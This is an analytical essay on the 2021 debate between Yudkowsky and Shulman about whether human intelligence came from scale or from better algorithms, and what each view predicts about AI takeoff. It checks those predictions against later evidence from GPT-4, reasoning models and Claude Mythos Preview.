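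Some of Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it could still make sophisticated tools. Better brain organisation might explain this, though the species may also have inherited techniques from larger-brained ancestors.

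Yudkowsky told Cotra that he would look harder for dated mutations in brain genes if such evidence could change minds. Geneticists have found many human-specific changes, but several mainly add neurons. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that arose after the split from chimpanzees, causes neuron-producing cells to multiply. In 2025 Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues gave mice the human version of a stretch of DNA that controls another gene, and the mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons.

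Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues found in 2021 that mice with the human gene *SRGAP2C* had more connections between cortical neurons and were better at learning to tell sensations apart. In 2024 Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues transplanted human neurons into mouse brains and found that the neurons' synapses matured much faster when *SRGAP2C* and a related gene were less active. So these genes seem to keep human synapses immature for longer, which might extend the period of learning. The extra connections support Yudkowsky's idea of better circuits, while the slow development fits Shulman's point about longer training.

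In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared one region of the cortex across five primate species and found nearly the same mix of cell types in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Only a few hundred genes had a distinctively human pattern of activity. These genes could still change how a brain learns, but nobody has measured how much any of these differences adds to human reasoning.

### How much was Yudkowsky claiming?

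In 2008 Yudkowsky credited the human advantage to "a whole bag of design improvements", and in a 2013 paper he said most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly algorithmic. Yet in the same paper he wrote that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and described human intelligence as the icing on a chimpanzee cake.

His explanation was that evolution had too little time to build a new kind of brain. If one mutation is useful only after another has become common, the two have to spread in sequence. By Yudkowsky's formula, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. About 114 such mutations could spread one after another in 100,000 generations, and independent mutations can spread at the same time. So evolution still had time to make many small improvements to the brain's algorithms.

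By 2021 he was most confident about a much older change, which gave hominins better algorithms than dinosaurs. He estimated that about 95% of that advantage was already present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This doesn't mean that 95% of the chimp-human gap was already there, since a few later changes could have had large effects. He also thought, less confidently, that many mutations affecting brain circuits had spread while hominin brains grew, because he doubted that the older algorithms were good enough for size alone to explain the rest of the gap.

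Cotra had asked about chimpanzees and humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that he had misread her question after she noticed that his arguments were about dinosaurs and humans. The next day, in the log of Shulman and Yudkowsky, she interpreted his position as being that there had been no giant algorithmic innovation between chimpanzees and humans. A reader disputed her interpretation in the comments, arguing that Yudkowsky still expected important innovations in the human line, including one that let the same mind make hand axes and eventually spaceships. Yudkowsky's words are consistent with such an innovation, but his argument from dinosaurs gives no reason to place it after the split from chimpanzees.

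Christiano thought any improvement in brain algorithms came before humans and chimpanzees split. Chimpanzees are already about as clever as non-human animals get, he said, so whatever made humans exceptional was probably at work in their shared ancestors too. Otherwise, two remarkable things would have happened to the same family of apes by coincidence. Birds and primates also show faster brain growth than other animals, which Yudkowsky said he would expect if intelligence depended on algorithms. Christiano agreed, provided that chimpanzees and birds already had the good algorithms.

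The remaining question was how many later changes there were and how large they were. Christiano would accept that one difference between humans and their smaller-brained ancestors was as important as the transformer, if Yudkowsky accepted about ten similar ones further back. Yudkowsky asked about 27 and 243 such differences. Christiano didn't believe there could have been 27 changes that large, and geneticists have yet to identify one.

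## What does each reading predict about AI, and what has happened since 2021?

Shulman and Yudkowsky both used the chimp-human gap as evidence of how ability responds to more scale or better algorithms. Each then assumed that AI's ability would respond similarly.

### From apes to AI

Yudkowsky's inference runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution turned an ape into a human in a few million years, with a brain only three or four times as large.
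2. Humans became far more capable than the extra size would explain.
3. Better algorithms, or a threshold, must therefore have made extra brain tissue much more useful.
4. AI developers are looking for improvements of the same kind.
5. So one discovery could lift an AI system far above the earlier trend.

Shulman starts from the same gap and ends elsewhere:

1. Humans got more neurons of the same kind, a longer childhood and a growing stock of knowledge.
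2. AI systems also improve with more size, training and data.
3. Developers add these in steps and can measure the result of each step.
4. So AI abilities should rise along fairly predictable curves.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's version is the timing of the discovery. By 2021 he was most confident of an improvement in brain algorithms that came long before chimpanzees and humans split. In the log of Shulman and Yudkowsky's discussion, Cotra asked why the AI counterpart of that improvement should still be in the future. She suggested it might have been the neural network itself, or backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network during training, in which case developers would already have the good algorithm and only need to enlarge it. If Yudkowsky had something like the transformer in mind, she added, past software trends already included such discoveries. His next message discussed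 salaries and model sizes rather than her question.

Shulman's version predicts a smooth curve, which can still be steep. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a forecast in this spirit and credited Shulman with many of the core ideas. Davidson started from data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points. At that rate, making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 such increases and adds roughly 120 points. An AI model ten times as large might also need ten times the training data, and therefore about 100 times the computation. Davidson called this extrapolation heroic and gave other evidence more weight, but the full model's median forecast was still only three years between AI that could readily automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it.

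The same arithmetic makes the chimp-human gap look small. A model 3.5 times as large, trained on 3.5 times the data, needs about 12 times the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would reach a 12-fold increase in under two years. Yudkowsky thought predictable returns would make intelligence less dangerous, but they might give only a year or two of extra warning.

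### Is AI missing the human threshold?

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, told Yudkowsky in another of the 2021 conversations that he had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling, but changed his mind when he looked at the details. He argued that culture made the human jump sharp because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from. AI systems learn from human writing from the start, so they can't make a sudden gain by acquiring culture. People also do whatever an AI can't. If a program handles nine steps of a job and a person does the tenth, automating the tenth adds something, but most of the benefit has already arrived.

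Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth stretches. He thought humans had happened to reach one involving communication or culture, and he expected AI to reach different ones. He also pointed out that brains don't "scale and mesh", while developers can run more and more of an AI. Ngo answered that it was hard at the time to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power while it was running. He was right in 2021, but developers have since found ways to do it.

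Yudkowsky largely agreed that people would fill the gaps in AI's abilities. He expected companies to build products that combined mostly human work with one thing an AI did well. This was partly why he expected AI to have little economic effect until it could do without people altogether. Ngo's argument gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump, but it can't rule out a threshold that humans never reached.

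Yudkowsky had already considered a similar objection in 2013, that humans are so far ahead mainly because they can accumulate knowledge at all. A species crosses that threshold only once, so a better mind couldn't repeat the gain. He replied that humans may be only 1% of the way past it. People pass on only a small part of what they know through speech, but AIs might copy whole skills to each other and run thousands of duplicates of their best scientist.

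He also gave the obvious answer to this, that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might lose to a hundred million who share a little. But he asked why the printing press had done so much if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit.

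Yudkowsky thought the case for a one-time gain in general reasoning was weaker still. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't, such as the number 37, but many people never manage linear algebra. He saw no sign that humans had reached a limit, and he listed abilities they lack: moving onto more hardware, rewriting their own code, and following very long chains of thought without error. He was "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds lie in the past, though he admitted that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a threshold.

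### The signs named in 2021

Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would count as evidence for his own view, and the logs contain three tests that still matter:

- **A sudden improvement in programming or mathematics.** Shulman's sign was "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. (Loss is a model's error.) The cause had to be a local discovery much bigger than the transformer, not more scale. Yudkowsky thought such kinks "much more likely" on his view but not required, and he didn't predict them within three years. He also doubted that the discovery had to be much bigger than the transformer.
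- **A stall.** Yudkowsky's own sign was that GPT-type systems would stop improving much until someone found an architectural innovation. He thought this would favour a difference in kind between humans and their ape ancestors. Christiano called "any" innovation a silly bar, since GPT-3 already included small changes. Yudkowsky answered that a single innovation can have large effects, but declined to say which ones would count, because he didn't want to help anyone find them.
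- **The reach of scaling laws.** These formulas had held while computation grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Shulman was therefore "pretty confident" about the next couple, but not about ten more. Yudkowsky thought a breakdown was likelier somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. His precedent was processor speed, which climbed for years and then levelled off.

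Yudkowsky already counted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for the other side. But he compared betting on trends to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because a forecaster gains a little each time a trend continues and loses much more when it stops.

### GPT-4 stayed on the curve

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By outside estimates, it used around 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3, a little under two orders of magnitude. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its score on part of HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with at most a thousandth. So there was no kink in programming, and scaling laws held over the range Shulman trusted.

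Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be very surprised if GPT-4 followed the trends on the graphs but didn't seem much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep rising with the benchmarks, and they did. In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to get. GPT-4 is the clearest success for Shulman's reading since 2021.

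### Reasoning models bent it

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

AI progress has sped up since then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their method is prone to false alarms, and detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found strong evidence of acceleration in later data, on three of four measures (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved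 two to three times as fast as other models.

The acceleration came in the fields Shulman had named. The three measures that showed it lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a test of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Scores on Putnam problems also rose very quickly. In 2024 the best theorem-proving programs solved only a handful of the problems in PutnamBench, where a computer checks the proofs. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with proofs in ordinary language. The formats differ, so the two results can't be treated as a single trend.

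It is less clear whether one discovery caused the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation per question, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning at about the same time. Some estimates also place the acceleration before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in its general index in April 2024, five months before that model. It also finds a break in October 2024 in the time horizons measured by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the METR break to February or March and points out that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

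The discovery was also too small to be the sign Shulman described. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training computation. Estimates for the transformer range from sevenfold to several hundredfold, so the gain from reasoning was not "much bigger". The discovery did not stay local for long either, since DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Shulman counted ten years of gains in one year as a drastic jump, and this was closer to two years of gains.

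Yudkowsky can reasonably claim some support here, because he had said that a discovery the size of the transformer could be enough to sharply improve AI. It is harder to judge whether progress stalled, which was the sign he proposed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, up from 1.60 for GPT-4, so conventional models were still improving. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months before GPT-4.5, scored 2.16. Developers could still make progress without a new method, but they needed one to keep up the pace. The new method changed how they trained and ran the models but kept the transformer.

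### Claude Mythos Preview came months early

Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described the model's hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

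The gain in finding flaws is uncertain. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people were looking much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), saw no break in the trend after allowing for the time since earlier models and a renewed increase in model size. But he thought the ability to increase size again was effectively a break. On that reading, the jump came mostly from scale. Steady progress can have sudden effects when it takes a system past the level a task requires. A seven-month lead is modest, but it was enough to make the model's hacking ability a practical danger.

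In a 2021 comment on a document of Ngo's, Shulman had described one way this could happen. He said that fewer errors per step could have disproportionately large effects on work that needs long chains of reasoning. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right will almost never finish, while one that gets 99.9% right will finish more than a third of the time. Real systems can check and repair their work, so their success depends less sharply on the error rate, but a steady fall in errors could still produce a sudden run of proofs.

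Impressive proofs would also fit Yudkowsky's view. He said in 2021 that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not an AI designing molecular machinery.

### A few large discoveries or many small ones?

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no change to 50-fold. At the sixfold rate, if training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for a little over half of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. In 2021 Shulman cited an older figure from image recognition, where the computation needed halved every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Algorithms have probably mattered more than he would have guessed from that figure. But many small improvements can add up to a smooth curve, so this favours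 Yudkowsky only if a few large discoveries produced most of the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling, made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They trained small language models with and without various improvements made since 2017, such as better ways of encoding word order, and most of these saved less than half the computation. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the older networks it replaced, grew with scale. It was about 77-fold at the computation levels of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at those of 2023. Chinchilla scaling added another factor of 3.7.

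This looks much like Yudkowsky's account of the brain, in which better algorithms made extra neurons more valuable. However, the study extrapolates far beyond the models it tested, the largest of which had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out reasoning models and other changes since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used historical results instead of new experiments and put the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold. That gain was 20% of nine years of algorithmic progress, or nearly two years at the ordinary rate.

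Even the larger estimate doesn't imply a sudden jump in ability. Much of the transformer's benefit arrived only over several years, as developers spent more on computing. A discovery can therefore be as important as Yudkowsky expected and still produce the gradual progress Shulman expected. It can also be hard to recognise at first, because the small experiments researchers can afford may show little of its benefit at full scale.
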